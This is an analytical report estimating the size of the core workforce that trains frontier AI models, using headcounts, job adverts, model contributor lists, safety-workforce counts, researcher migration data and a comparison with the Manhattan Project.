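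Market-research firms such as Revelio often report more staff than journalists do, and they don't publish their methods in enough detail to settle why. Anthropic's filing allows a check on Revelio's figures. Revelio counted 4,747 Anthropic employees in June 2026, which was 2,818 more than a year earlier, so its figure for June 2025 was 1,929. If Anthropic grew steadily between the dates for which it has given official numbers, it had about 4,100 employees at the end of June 2026 and about 1,530 a year earlier. On that assumption, Revelio's count was about 15% too high in 2026 and about 25% too high in 2025. Uneven hiring could explain some of the gap, but only if Anthropic hired faster early in both periods.

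Revelio gives a median salary of $14,000 for Anthropic staff in Sub-Saharan Africa, but Epoch's study of job adverts found no sales jobs at Anthropic anywhere in Africa, and research jobs there seem even less likely. Revelio may be counting contractors, or people whose online profiles name Anthropic for some other reason, such as labelling data for one of its suppliers. Profiles that people forgot to update after leaving would also inflate the count.

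Commercial counts can also be too low. TrueUp, a site that tracks technology jobs, listed 3,000 Anthropic employees in June 2026, a number the company had probably passed by early March. Contrary Research's own count of 1,097 "as of 2025" would have been right for only a few weeks near the start of that year. When counts for two developers come from different providers, the gap between them may reflect differences between the providers rather than the developers.

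### What the companies were hiring for

In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, a study for Epoch AI, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) classified the roles that the leading developers had open in early March 2026. The largest category at both Anthropic and OpenAI was "go-to-market" roles, meaning sales and closely related work. Their share of open roles had risen in a year from 17% to 31% at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. Research made up only 12% of open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI.

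Some of the growth in sales-related hiring came from jobs that sound technical. Both companies were advertising for engineers who help customers fit AI into their business, with titles such as "forward deployed engineer" and "solutions architect". Over the year, the share of these roles rose from 5% to 11% at Anthropic and from 11% to 17% at OpenAI, where they account for more than half of the rise. People in these jobs may be excellent programmers who do no work on training models.

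Company announcements match the adverts. In September 2025 Anthropic planned a fivefold increase within the year in the team that helps customers apply its models, and planned to triple its workforce outside the United States, according to Reuters' *Anthropic to triple overseas workforce as AI demand soars beyond US* (2025). OpenAI set up a separate subsidiary for such work. Verdict's *OpenAI submits confidential IPO filing, timing and terms undecided* reports that about 150 engineers and specialists from a consultancy OpenAI had bought were due to join it. It is also unclear whether OpenAI's headline staff total, an undated press figure, includes the staff of a subsidiary like this.

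Denain and Hutcheson mention that OpenAI's 21 openings for chip development were 3% of its list, which implies about 700 roles in total, including about 50 in research and nearly 200 in sales and related work. OpenAI also had 15 openings for a consumer device and seven in robotics. Together with the chip roles, that is about 40 openings, nearly as many as in research, although a few may fall under both headings. Chip designers and robotics engineers are technical staff, but most of them don't train frontier models, so even a perfect count of technical staff would be larger than the core group.

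Only 52% of Anthropic's open sales roles were in the United States, with 29% in Europe and 19% in the Asia-Pacific region. In TrueUp's June 2026 list, 77% of all Anthropic's openings were in the United States and 71% were in the San Francisco Bay Area. If both sources are right, and the mix of roles hadn't changed much since March, close to 90% of non-sales openings were in the United States. Overseas growth at Anthropic is therefore weak evidence that its research is spreading to other countries.

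### How far total headcount overstates research growth

Some of the new staff are clearly not researchers, but it is harder to tell how many from job adverts. Denain and Hutcheson stress that a single listing for a research engineer might lead to one hire, ten, or none, and that a team with 20 openings could be large and growing or might not exist yet.

Total headcount can greatly overstate the growth in research staff. Anthropic gained about 3,340 people in the year to September 2026. If 30% of its staff were researchers at the start, which is a guess, and 12% of the new hires were, matching the share in its March adverts, then its research staff would have grown from about 590 to about 990. That is growth by a factor of 1.7, compared with 2.7 for the whole company.

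If each research advert led to three times as many hires as any other advert, research would account for about 29% of the new people, and research staff would have grown about 2.6 times, almost as fast as the company. A long-running advert for research engineers could easily lead to several hires, but so could one for salespeople. The jump in the sales share makes it likely that research grew more slowly than the total, but the adverts don't show by how much, and they come from a single month in a year of very fast hiring.

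The research category in the adverts also leaves out some of the work of training a model. Someone who keeps thousands of chips running during a training run would probably be listed under engineering. Research openings alone would therefore understate the size of the technical side, while total headcount would overstate it.

### An upper limit

A reliable total sets an upper limit on technical staff, so Anthropic can't have employed more than 5,300 researchers and engineers at the end of September 2026. If OpenAI's 4,000 is about right, the two companies together had at most about 9,300. The true number must be well below that, given the sales teams, but there is no official breakdown by role to give a tighter limit. Revelio's 29% for engineering would give about 1,540 at Anthropic, but that isn't a safe upper limit because sorting people by their online profiles works badly at these companies.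 Many engineers and researchers there share the vague title "member of technical staff", and the profile-based search for researchers described earlier found only nine at Anthropic.

Even the upper limit includes only people on the company's own payroll. Many developers rent computing power from cloud companies, whose engineers maintain the machines. In March, Anthropic advertised for a mechanical engineer to direct cooling designs that outside firms produce, and for someone to manage the partners who deliver its data centres. Developers also differ in how they get human-labelled data. xAI had 27 openings for labelling work on its own staff, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind advertised no dedicated labelling jobs. Two developers could therefore use the same amount of labour but report very different staff totals.

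The limit of 9,300 for two companies is too high to help much in estimating the size of the core group. It is compatible with the estimate, quoted earlier, that fewer than 1,000 people could build a new frontier model, but equally with a figure of several thousand.

Staff totals are even less informative about experience. Ignoring the few who may have left and come back, at least 63% of the people Anthropic employed in September 2026 had joined within the previous twelve months, because the company had only about 1,960 employees a year before. Some of the newcomers had probably led training runs at other developers, and others had been hired to sell software in Tokyo or Dublin.

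## What lists of model contributors show about the core group

Staff totals include salespeople and lawyers, so they set only a loose maximum on the number of people who train frontier models. Contributor lists get closer to the people who did the work, and some sort the names by role. Reports on large models list anywhere from several dozen people to more than 3,000, far more than ordinary research papers do. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026), a study of AI preprints (papers posted online before peer review), puts the average team at about 4.2 authors in 2021 and 5.4 in 2025.

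### How many people developers credit

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on an early open model (one whose parameters anyone can download), credits 68 people: 13 leaders, 28 core contributors and 27 others. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists more than 200 core contributors alone. Meta is unusual in defining its tiers. A core contributor to Llama 3 worked on it for at least two-thirds of the project's duration, and an ordinary contributor for at least a fifth.

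Google marks core contributors to Gemma, its family of smaller open models. *Gemma* (2024) lists 12, *Gemma 2* (2024) lists 28 and the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) lists 76. Developers with less money than Google credit similar numbers of core contributors. In the *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026), the South Korean telecoms company SK Telecom lists 60 people, 25 of them core. *Atria Dawn* (2026) lists two project leads and 34 core contributors, and the *Sage S2.1 Flash Technical Report* (2026) lists 54 core contributors. The start-up Reflection lists its team alphabetically in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), without showing who did what.

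The report on Google's flagship model, Gemini 2.5, is at the other extreme, with 3,295 authors. The figure comes from Slashdot's *Google Hides Secret Message In Name List of 3,295 AI Researchers*, which quotes Ars Technica. The first initials of the first 43 names spell a message, so the order of the names doesn't show who mattered most.

| Model | Report or release | People counted | What the count covers |
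|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | more than 200 | All functions, including communications and legal |
| Llama 2 (Meta) | July 2023 | 68 | 13 leaders, 28 core, 27 others |
| Gemma (Google) | March 2024 | 12 | Core only |
| Llama 3 (Meta) | July 2024 | more than 200 | Second tier only |
| Gemma 2 (Google) | August 2024 | 28 | Core only |
| Gemini 2.5 (Google) | July 2025 | 3,295 | All named authors |
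| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 483 | Researchers plus marketing, design and leadership |
| A.X K1 (SK Telecom) | January 2026 | 60 | 25 core, 35 others |
| Gemma 4 (Google) | July 2026 | 76 | Core only |
| Atria Dawn | September 2026 | 36 | 2 leads, 34 core |
| Sage S2.1 Flash | November 2026 | 54 | Core only |

The Gemini and GPT-5 figures come from journalists, and the rest are direct counts of the names. Most of the short lists belong to models that were never at the frontier. A team of 60 can evidently build a large language model, but this doesn't show that 60 people could match the best one.

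Adding up the credits on every model released in a year would also count a stable team once per release. Of the 36 leads and core contributors to Atria Dawn, 34 are also core contributors to Sage S2.1 Flash, two months later. The two lists total 90 names but only 56 people. The overlap is weaker for Gemma, where six of the twelve people in the first core group are also in the core group for Gemma 4, more than two years later.

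### A closer look at GPT-4

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) has the most informative credits of these because OpenAI sorted people by what they worked on: pre-training, long context (letting the model handle longer inputs), vision, reinforcement learning and alignment, evaluation, and deployment. Each area has its own core contributors, usually with a line on what they were responsible for.

OpenAI marked 73 different people as core outside pre-training. Of these, 32 worked on evaluation or deployment, including the programming interface, usage policy and monitoring for misuse. The remaining 41 worked on long context, vision or reinforcement learning, and even they include product managers for human-labelled data. So "core contributor" in a credits list covers more than the core group of people who mainly design and run training.

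One set of headings comes much closer to that. OpenAI credits 24 people with "training run babysitting" during pre-training, which means watching the run and dealing with problems. Nine people did the same for vision, and another list names 12 for the flagship reinforcement-learning runs. Together the lists name 38 different people, because several appear more than once.

OpenAI had about 375 employees in February 2023, a month before it published the GPT-4 report, so those 38 were roughly a tenth of the company. The true share was probably higher, because the company was smaller while it was training GPT-4. The full list of more than 200 names amounts to over half the company. OpenAI also thanks everyone it hadn't named, including the recruiting and finance teams, since almost everyone at a lab that size had some connection with its main model.

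The count of 38 covers the people who did the job on one model in one year. Other people at OpenAI may have been able to do it, and some of the 38 may have spent most of their time on something else.

### What makes the lists too long or too short

Much of the length of these lists comes from people whose work has little to do with training. The GPT-4 credits include 14 people for communications, four for legal work and six for contracts, pricing and finance. In the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), on a later model, OpenAI also credits senior leaders, lawyers and the people who wrote the blog post. The Economist looked at 483 contributors to GPT-5 and found that they included marketing, design and leadership staff as well as AI researchers (translated into Spanish in La Nación as *China está ganando la carrera por el talento de la IA*).

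*Gemini 2.5* (2025) probably lists 3,295 names partly because it covers a whole family of models, from small, cheap ones to the most capable, and Google may also be generous with credit. If most of those people had worked mainly on training, Google alone would have had several times as many frontier researchers as some insiders think exist in the world. It is much more likely that the list includes nearly everyone who had any part in the project.

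Some lists leave out people who were essential. OpenAI thanks Microsoft for designing and managing the infrastructure used to train GPT-4 but doesn't name the engineers. Meta thanks more than 150 people by name for help with Llama 3 but doesn't count them as contributors. It counts only people who worked on the project for at least a fifth of its duration, which would exclude a specialist who spent two weeks fixing a fault that had stopped the run. Data labellers hardly ever appear. The Gemma lists understate how many people it takes to build such a model from scratch, because Gemma relies on research and technology from Gemini, and most of the people credited on Gemini aren't in the Gemma core group.

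Some developers don't name individual contributors. Anthropic has usually published the system cards for its Claude models under the company's name alone, so contributor lists provide almost no evidence about one of the two or three most important developers.

### Where the insiders' figures come from

People in the industry tend to give estimates well below the totals from the longer contributor lists, and journalists often repeat these estimates. An opinion piece on The Blaze, an American conservative news site, quotes an entrepreneur as saying that "only a couple hundred people in the world" have the deep expertise to train cutting-edge models, but gives no date or occasion for the quotation. The entrepreneur is very probably the Databricks executive who agreed, in The Verge in late 2024, that fewer than 1,000 researchers could build a new frontier model. If so, two of the best-known estimates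 come from one person and differ by a factor of about five.

He had an interest both as an employer competing for researchers and as a seller, because Databricks sold model-training services that looked more valuable when researchers were scarce.

In August 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the competition for researchers as a bet that a "medium-sized handful of people" would make the breakthroughs that lead to superintelligence (Ma, 2025, *Sam Altman says the AI talent war is a bet*). Rivals, above all Meta, were then offering researchers, including OpenAI's, enormous pay packages. His remark is about who will make future discoveries, though it is sometimes treated as a headcount. Someone could believe that a few dozen people will have the important ideas and also that thousands can train a model once those ideas are known.

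Neither man published a method, a list of the skills he had in mind or a definition of "frontier", so nobody can check or update their numbers. The numbers may still be right, since people who hire for these jobs know things outsiders don't.

### A step-by-step estimate

A rough calculation can at least show where its uncertainty comes from. It multiplies four inputs:

core group = total staff × technical share × training share × scale-up to all developers

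Anthropic's 5,300 staff and OpenAI's 4,000 add up to 9,300. OpenAI's figure is undated, so the high estimate assumes that OpenAI now has as many staff as Anthropic, for a total of 10,600.

The technical share is the proportion of staff who do research or engineering. Revelio Labs estimated that 29% of Anthropic's staff worked in engineering, and research and development staff received about 46% of pay at OpenAI's British subsidiary. The estimate uses a rounded range of 30% to 50%.

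The training share is the proportion of technical staff whose main work is designing and running training, and it is the hardest input to estimate. Many engineers at these companies build products, adapt models for customers, or work on security and chips. The contributor lists are only a weak guide. Leaders and core contributors make up 41 of the 68 names for Llama 2, but only 12 of the first 89 for Gemma. Both lists leave out technical staff who didn't work on the model, so the share of all technical staff should be lower than the Llama 2 figure. The estimate uses a range of 10% to 40%.

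The scale-up factor adds people at developers other than Anthropic and OpenAI. A factor of 1.5 would mean that Google DeepMind is the only other frontier developer and has as many such people as the average of Anthropic and OpenAI. A factor of 4 would mean that all other developers, including Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers, have three times as many as Anthropic and OpenAI combined. The factor is a judgement because no comparable staff figures exist for these developers, and it depends partly on how far behind the leader a model can be and still count as "frontier".

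| Input | Low | Middle | High | Result if only this input changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total staff, Anthropic and OpenAI | 9,300 | 10,000 | 10,600 | 1,860 to 2,120 |
| Technical share | 30% | 40% | 50% | 1,500 to 2,500 |
| Training share | 10% | 20% | 40% | 1,000 to 4,000 |
| Scale-up to all developers | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4 | 1,200 to 3,200 |

The middle values give 2,000 people. Setting all four inputs low gives about 420 and setting them all high gives about 8,500, although they are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. The training share adds the most uncertainty, followed by the number of developers. The range would narrow a lot if any large lab disclosed how many of its people work on training, but an exact headcount from OpenAI would barely change it.

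The middle values imply that the core group makes up 8% of a company's total staff. That is a little below the 10% of OpenAI's staff who watched over GPT-4's training runs, as one would expect now that the companies have hired so many salespeople. It also falls between the research shares of open jobs in March 2026, which were 12% at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI, though research jobs include work other than training, and some training work is classed as engineering.

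The list of GPT-5 contributors is another check. If OpenAI's staff grew at the rate the press figures suggest, it had about 2,300 employees a year before it reached 4,000, and 8% of that is about 180. This would be a bit over a third of the 483 contributors The Economist examined, which is plausible for a list that includes marketing and design staff.

The insiders' figure of "fewer than 1,000" is in the lower part of the range for 2026, and "a couple hundred" is below even the lowest combination of inputs. But the insiders may have been about right when they spoke. With the staff figures for 2023, about 300 at Anthropic and 770 at OpenAI, the same middle shares give roughly 210 people worldwide. For the end of 2024 they give about 460, assuming that OpenAI grew at its average rate. The close match is partly luck, because smaller companies with fewer salespeople probably had a larger share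 of their staff on training, and there were fewer developers near the frontier. A 2024 figure is out of date in late 2026, because the staff of the two companies has grown fourfold since then.

The calculation counts only people now employed to do this work, not everyone who could do it. It leaves out anyone who has trained a large model and since moved to a university or a start-up outside the field. SK Telecom's list of A.X K1 contributors shows that ten of the 60, including four of the 25 core contributors, had a different affiliation by the time the report came out. Some of them may well have gone to other labs. The calculation also includes many people who are new to the job and couldn't yet lead a training run. A core group of about 2,000 with a few hundred experienced leaders would be consistent with everything above, but none of the lists measures experience.

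### The AI safety workforce

People often compare the number who build frontier models with the number who work on making them safe. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the most detailed public estimate of the second group. It puts the field at about 1,100 full-time equivalents (two half-time workers count as one), with 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. The same author estimated 400 for 2022, 300 of them technical.

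The author listed every organisation they could find, 70 on the technical side, and estimated the number of staff at each from its team page, LinkedIn and published work. The author called the final figure for each "an intuitive guess". This method works fairly well for a nine-person organisation that lists everyone on its team page, but badly for a company of thousands, where the author had to infer the size of the safety teams from research agendas and publications.

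The figures for the large labs are therefore doubtful. The technical list gives Anthropic 40 people, Google DeepMind 30, OpenAI 15 and Meta 5, for a total of 90, or 15% of the technical total. Anthropic presents safety as its purpose, yet 40 people would be about 2% of the roughly 1,960 employees it had in September 2025. One reader replied that Google DeepMind's safety team alone had more than 40 people, and another was surprised by how small the numbers for Anthropic and Google DeepMind were. The author agreed that they might be too low and that counting staff who sometimes work on safety could add a lot.

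Another reader noticed that the post had revised the figures for past years upwards. In 2022 the author had estimated that the technical field had fewer than 50 people in 2016, but the new estimate was above 100. The reader argued that if the author keeps discovering groups that had existed for years, the true current total is probably 50 to 100% higher, or 900 to 1,200 technical researchers. The author replied that part of the revision came from a change of model. The new model assumes that each organisation has always had its present size, so it counts Google DeepMind's 30 safety researchers from 2010, when the company was founded.

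That assumption overstates past staff numbers and understates growth. The post reports that technical staff grew 21% a year, but an increase from 300 in 2022 to 604 in 2025 is about 26% a year. Some of that increase also comes from better counting.

Taken at face value, the figures of 600 technical safety researchers and about 2,000 people in the core group give a ratio of roughly one to three. With the reader's correction, it is closer to one to two. Depending on the core-group estimate, the ratio ranges from more safety researchers than frontier trainers to one safety researcher for every fourteen trainers. Some safety researchers work on post-training and would count in both groups. The safety figure also includes academic groups and small non-profits that have never had access to a frontier model's training, so it is a poor guide to how many people work on safety where the models are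 built.

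## How researchers move between countries and cities

Staff totals and contributor lists show where people work at one moment, but not how many researchers move into or out of a country. Nobody keeps a full record of these moves for AI, so analysts infer them from papers, online career profiles and visa records, each of which misses different people.

### How analysts detect a move

Papers list each author's institution, so an analyst can infer a move when someone's papers list a Beijing university until 2018 and a Californian company from 2019. These records go back decades, but papers come out months after the work, so moves appear to happen later than they did. A researcher who joins a company that publishes little disappears from the records, and a visiting student can look like a migrant. Database builders also have to guess whether papers under one name come from one person, which is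 hard with Chinese names in the Latin alphabet because so many people share them.

Online profiles cover people who never publish, but people update their profiles late, and many still list a job as current after losing it.

Visa records are the most reliable evidence of who had permission to come. *Where Will Tomorrow's AI Geniuses Go?* (Lang, Zhukov and colleagues, 2025), a report from the consultancy BCG, uses salaries from 2024 applications for the H-1B, the main American work visa for skilled foreigners. But an application shows only what an employer planned, not whether the person later left, and people who become permanent residents no longer appear in visa records. The report also uses an American government survey of whether new doctoral graduates intend to stay, and some of them will change their minds.

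Looking people up one by one avoids most of these errors, but it is only practical for small groups.

### The 89% fall in moves to the United States

*Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of Stanford HAI's AI Index, reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen 89% since 2017, with an 80% drop in the latest year.

The data come from Zeki, which also supplied the count of 220,520 American authors and inventors. According to the appendix to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), Zeki identified 658,000 authors and inventors outside China. Zeki covers 21 countries and infers where people live from their career histories. If a profile gives no end date for the latest job, it assumes the person is still there.

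The headline refers to people moving to the United States, but the chart shows net flow, meaning arrivals minus departures. For example, if 1,000 people arrive in a month and 870 leave, the net gain is 130. If arrivals then fall to 950 and departures rise to 924, the net gain drops by 80%, to 26, although arrivals have dropped by only 5%. The chart doesn't show how much of the actual fall came from fewer arrivals and how much from more departures.

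The American values also look oddly small, at 324.6 for the 2022 peak and 26.0 for 2025. They are almost certainly monthly averages, because every country's 2025 value becomes a whole number of people when multiplied by twelve, allowing for rounding. Canada's −7.08, for example, becomes a loss of 85 people over the year. If the headline percentages use the same series, the path looks like this:

| Year | Net gain per month | Net gain per year |
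|---|---|---|
| 2017 | about 236 | about 2,840 |
| 2022 (peak) | 324.6 | about 3,900 |
| 2024 | about 130 | about 1,560 |
| 2025 | 26.0 | 312 |

The 2017 and 2024 rows follow from the 89% and 80% falls, while Stanford HAI gives the other two monthly values.

Some of the press misread the 80% figure. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026), for example, says that 80% of the decline since 2017 occurred in the last year. The wording in *Inside the AI Index*, Stanford HAI's own summary, made this mistake easy: "That decline is accelerating, down 80% in the last year alone" (Lynch, 2026). The 80% is the drop from 2024 to 2025. The 2025 figure is 11% of the 2017 figure and 20% of the 2024 figure, so the 2024 figure was 55% of the 2017 figure. The last year accounts for 44 of the 89 points, or about half of the decline. Net flow rose until 2022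 and only then began to fall.

A country's AI workforce can grow even as its net inflow of researchers falls. In 2025 the United States had a net gain of 312 people, more than the 190 gained by the other seven gaining countries combined. India lost 203. The United States also has by far the most researchers, and it adds to them by training people at home.

The 2025 figure may be too low because Zeki keeps people at their last known location until they update their profiles. Missing moves in both directions would shrink the net flow, most of all in the latest year. If profiles had captured only half of the 2025 moves, the true net gain would be about 52 a month, and the one-year fall would be 60%, not 80%. Averaging over twelve months doesn't correct for the missing moves.

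The series may also leave out moves to and from China, which is not one of its 21 countries. Across those countries, the gains for 2025 add up to 502 people and the losses to 498. The totals would nearly match like this if the series counted only moves within the group, though the match could be a coincidence. If it does count only those moves, it omits people who move between China and the United States, the flow that American policymakers discuss most.

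Other trackers show a smaller decline, partly because they count all moves. BCG (2026) found that cross-border moves by AI talent fell 12% worldwide in 2025, while moves by people with doctorates fell 19%. The United States gained share in three of BCG's four talent categories but lost share in AI. BCG's tracker is proprietary, so outsiders can't check how BCG decides who counts as AI talent. Zeki's own 2025 report, as described in Tech.co's *US Is Starting to Suffer AI Talent Brain Drain* (2025), already put arrivals to and departures from the United States at "break even". That report covered about 800,000 people in 115 countries, so its dataset differs from the one Stanford HAI used.

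Estimates of migration also depend on how AI workers are defined. Lang and colleagues at BCG put the net inflow of foreign AI workers into the United States at 32,000 over three years, while Zeki's estimate peaks at about 3,900 in a year. The two are much closer as shares of their worker pools, at about 2.2% a year of BCG's 488,000 workers and, in the peak year, about 1.8% of Zeki's 2025 American total.

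The immigration policy changes of 2025 do not explain the whole fall, because about two-thirds of the drop from the 2022 peak in the table came before 2025. Lang and colleagues also found that the decline began more than two years before those changes, and they attribute most of it to slower hiring by American technology companies and less movement worldwide. Their explanation fits the early part of the fall better than the last year, when the AI developers were hiring very quickly.

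### Why most Chinese researchers stayed while fewer may be coming

In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, a Carnegie Endowment study, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) tracked individual researchers from MacroPolo's sample of 675 NeurIPS authors from 2019. In that sample, 100 authors had a first degree from China and worked at American institutions. Six years later, 87 of the 100 were still at American institutions, 10 had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and 3 were elsewhere.

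That is a six-year stay rate of 87%, with a margin of error of about 7 points because the sample is small. It is close to the roughly 90% that the study gives for past Chinese doctoral students. Of those who stayed, 41 worked in companies, 40 were professors and six were still doctoral students or in postdoctoral posts. All of them were already in the United States in 2019, so the rate does not cover people who were deciding whether to come in 2025.

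The number of researchers in a country depends on both its stay rate and its arrivals:

next year's stock = this year's stock × (1 − d) + A

Here d is the share who leave each year and A is the number who arrive. An 87% stay rate over six years means that about 2.3% leave each year. Start with 1,000 researchers and 100 arrivals a year, and the stock grows to about 1,700 in ten years. Cut arrivals by 89%, to 11 a year, and it shrinks to about 890. The stay rate is the same in both cases. After one year the second country would still have 988 of its original 1,000, so almost nobody would notice the change. (The 89% is only for illustration, since Zeki's figure doesn't cover arrivals from China.)

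A study that follows people who have already settled can fail to show for years that new arrivals have stopped. This delay matters more in AI than in slower-moving professions because so many people in AI joined the field recently.

There is stronger evidence that Chinese researchers stay in the United States than that fewer of them are coming. In 2019, 56% of authors with Chinese first degrees were at American institutions and 37% were at Chinese ones. Sheehan and Zhuang infer from the 2022 sample that more were choosing to remain in China, and The Economist's figure of nearly 70% in China by 2025 supports this. The share of Chinese-trained researchers who work in America has clearly fallen, but the total number of authors grew so much that the number of Chinese-trained authors there probably rose. If half of the 26,000 or so author places in 2025 went to people with Chinese first degrees,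 and 30% of those people worked abroad, they held about 3,900 places. Even if only half of those places were in the United States, the total would be about twice the roughly 900 of 2019.

### What DeepSeek's authors show

Many researchers at the Chinese developer DeepSeek seem to have worked only in China. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025), a study for the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, covers the 223 people who wrote DeepSeek's first five papers. OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, had affiliations for 201 of them. Of these, 111 had only ever had Chinese affiliations, and 49 had had an American one at some point. Most of the 49 had spent a single year in the United States, and nine had spent five years or more.

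A June 2026 update from the Hoover Institution (2026) covers seven DeepSeek papers with 356 authors. Of the 271 with known affiliations, 145, or 53.5%, had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions, down from 55.2% a year earlier. Among all 356, the share would be 65% if the 85 authors without known affiliations had all worked only at Chinese institutions, and 41% if none had. Only ten of the 31 people who contributed to every paper had purely Chinese careers, so DeepSeek's most regular contributors may have more foreign experience than the rest.

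The researchers' first conclusion from this is that China can now train frontier researchers who never pass through the United States. The data support it well. Even on the lowest assumption, about 145 people at one company fit that description.

Their other conclusion, that American institutions train researchers who then leave, goes further than the evidence. The update found that 70.3% of DeepSeek's internationally mobile contributors ended up in China. But everyone in the study had worked on a Chinese company's models, so most of them were bound to be in China. If 1,000 Chinese researchers trained in America, 900 stayed, and 50 of the 100 who returned joined DeepSeek, a study of DeepSeek's staff would find that all 50 had gone home and would miss the 900 who stayed. Measuring how many leave requires a sample that starts from people in the United States, as Carnegie's did, rather than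 from DeepSeek's author lists.

The affiliation data may also contain mistaken identities. Zegart and Johnston list a children's hospital and a pharmaceutical company among the current American affiliations of DeepSeek authors. Some of these authors could be outside collaborators, but it seems more likely that OpenAlex merged their records with those of other people with the same name. Such errors would inflate the number of authors with American ties and make careers look more international than they were.

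Even a few returning researchers can matter a great deal. Of the ten in Carnegie's sample who went to China, two founded companies, two took leadership roles at large technology firms and five became professors at leading universities.

### Concentration in a few metropolitan regions

Most published figures are by country, and the ones for cities measure different things. AI World mapped NeurIPS 2025 papers and identified Beijing, Shanghai and San Francisco as the three main hubs. In Paper Copilot's counts, Tsinghua and Peking University had 1,466 of the 12,046 authors in China, or 12%. That is a minimum for Beijing because it leaves out the city's companies and other institutes.

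The San Francisco Bay Area dominates more clearly in company data. In TrueUp's June 2026 list, 71% of Anthropic's job openings were there, making up about 92% of the company's openings in the United States. On the concentration index, a 71% share means the effective number of regions is below two, however the other openings are spread. Research jobs are probably even more concentrated. Investment is only a rough guide to where people work, but it is also concentrated in California. According to The Next Web, the state received $218 billion of the $285.9 billion of private AI investment in the United States in 2025, or 76%.

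DeepSeek and Alibaba both have their headquarters in Hangzhou, but DeepSeek's authors have links to institutions across China. Zegart and Johnston linked 53 of them to the Chinese Academy of Sciences and its institutes, 21 to Peking University, 16 to Tsinghua, and ten each to Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou and Nanjing University. These groups may overlap, but they suggest that a developer outside the largest hub can draw on people trained in several cities. The authors also had ties to 65 American institutions in 26 states.

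London's importance comes mainly from Google DeepMind. OpenAI's British subsidiary had an average headcount equal to only about 3% of the total that the press later reported for the whole company.

Clustering makes it easier to change employers without moving home, so know-how can spread quickly within a region. Lang and colleagues cite research showing that companies near universities produce more and better patents. As a counterexample, they note that much of the early work on deep neural networks took place around the University of Toronto, yet American companies benefited most from it.

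### Visas, recruitment and travel limits

American policy towards Chinese researchers tightened from 2018. Sheehan and Zhuang describe actual and proposed limits on student visas, long delays in renewals, and a series of prosecutions, many of which collapsed. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42% felt that the government had racially profiled them. The United States and China also restricted travel in 2020, and by December 2025 the number of daily flights between them was still less than 30% of what it had been before the pandemic.

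In May 2025 the American government suspended interviews for new student and exchange visas, then resumed them in June with closer checks of applicants' social media. Lang and colleagues also reported plans to limit the scheme that lets foreign students work after graduating and a proposed 56% cut to the National Science Foundation, a major funder of university computer science. Such measures affect future researchers more than current staff. In 2023, foreign nationals earned 55% of American doctorates in computer science and mathematics.

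A presidential proclamation in September 2025 added a $100,000 payment to new H-1B petitions for workers outside the United States. Later official guidance exempted people already in the country who switch to H-1B status, including students. The payment was due to expire in September 2026 unless extended. In December 2025 the government also weighted the annual H-1B lottery towards higher-paid jobs.

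Frontier developers can bear both changes more easily than start-ups can. In the 2024 visa applications that Lang and colleagues examined, technical AI roles at five American companies had an average salary of about $267,000, before shares and bonuses. A one-off $100,000 payment is little more than a third of a year's salary for these roles. Comparable jobs at five companies outside the United States and China paid about $134,000, so a researcher would still have a strong financial reason to move to America.

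The limited direct evidence suggests that pay outweighed policy, at least at first. In May 2025, BCG surveyed 40 senior recruiters, who said recruits often raised concerns about American policy. But they reported only a 1% decline over the previous three months in their ability to attract foreign nationals, and a 3% decline in their ability to keep them. The sample is tiny, and the survey predates the H-1B payment.

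China recruits researchers from abroad and places some restrictions on leaving. Its best-known programme for bringing scientists home, the Thousand Talents Plan, began in 2008 and offered returning researchers money and posts. Reuters reported in 2023 that a less public scheme called Qiming had replaced it. In October 2025 China introduced the K visa, which lets young foreign science and technology graduates come without a sponsoring employer. It is unclear how much these schemes achieve. Five of the ten returners in Carnegie's study became professors, as recruits to such programmes often do, but the study doesn't show whether any of them had taken part in one.

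The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities were advising leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States. The loss of state funding for trips to NeurIPS in 2026 also discourages academics from going. The effect of such advice is hard to measure because the advice rarely appears in published rules, and researchers who stay home because of it look the same in the data as those who never wanted to go.

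## How large nuclear and missile design teams were

The most obvious comparison for a core group of about 2,000 people is the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. The group is small compared with the whole project, which employed well over 100,000 people. It is large compared with the people who did the central calculations, who were a small part of the few thousand at the laboratory that designed the bombs.

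Team size can be measured at three levels. The whole programme is everyone on the payroll, including construction and factory workers. The central laboratory is the organisation that turned research into a working design. The design group is the people in that laboratory who worked mainly on the design, and it is the closest match to the core group in AI.

### The Manhattan Project as a whole

The Manhattan Project had 125,310 employees at its peak in June 1944, a number usually given as about 125,000. These figures come from *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013), a historian's analysis of a once-secret personnel report. Most of the employees built or ran the plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and Hanford, Washington, which produced the material for the bombs. Construction peaked first, in early 1944, and the plants then needed large staffs to operate them.

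A peak figure leaves out everyone who had already left or had not yet arrived. The Manhattan Project hired about 610,000 people by the end of 1946, and more than 560,000 left over the same period. Some left because construction was finished, but many quit or lost their jobs during the war. Turnover among Hanford's construction workers averaged 20% a month. Only 2% of those who resigned complained about wages, while illness, family, other jobs and living conditions were more common reasons.

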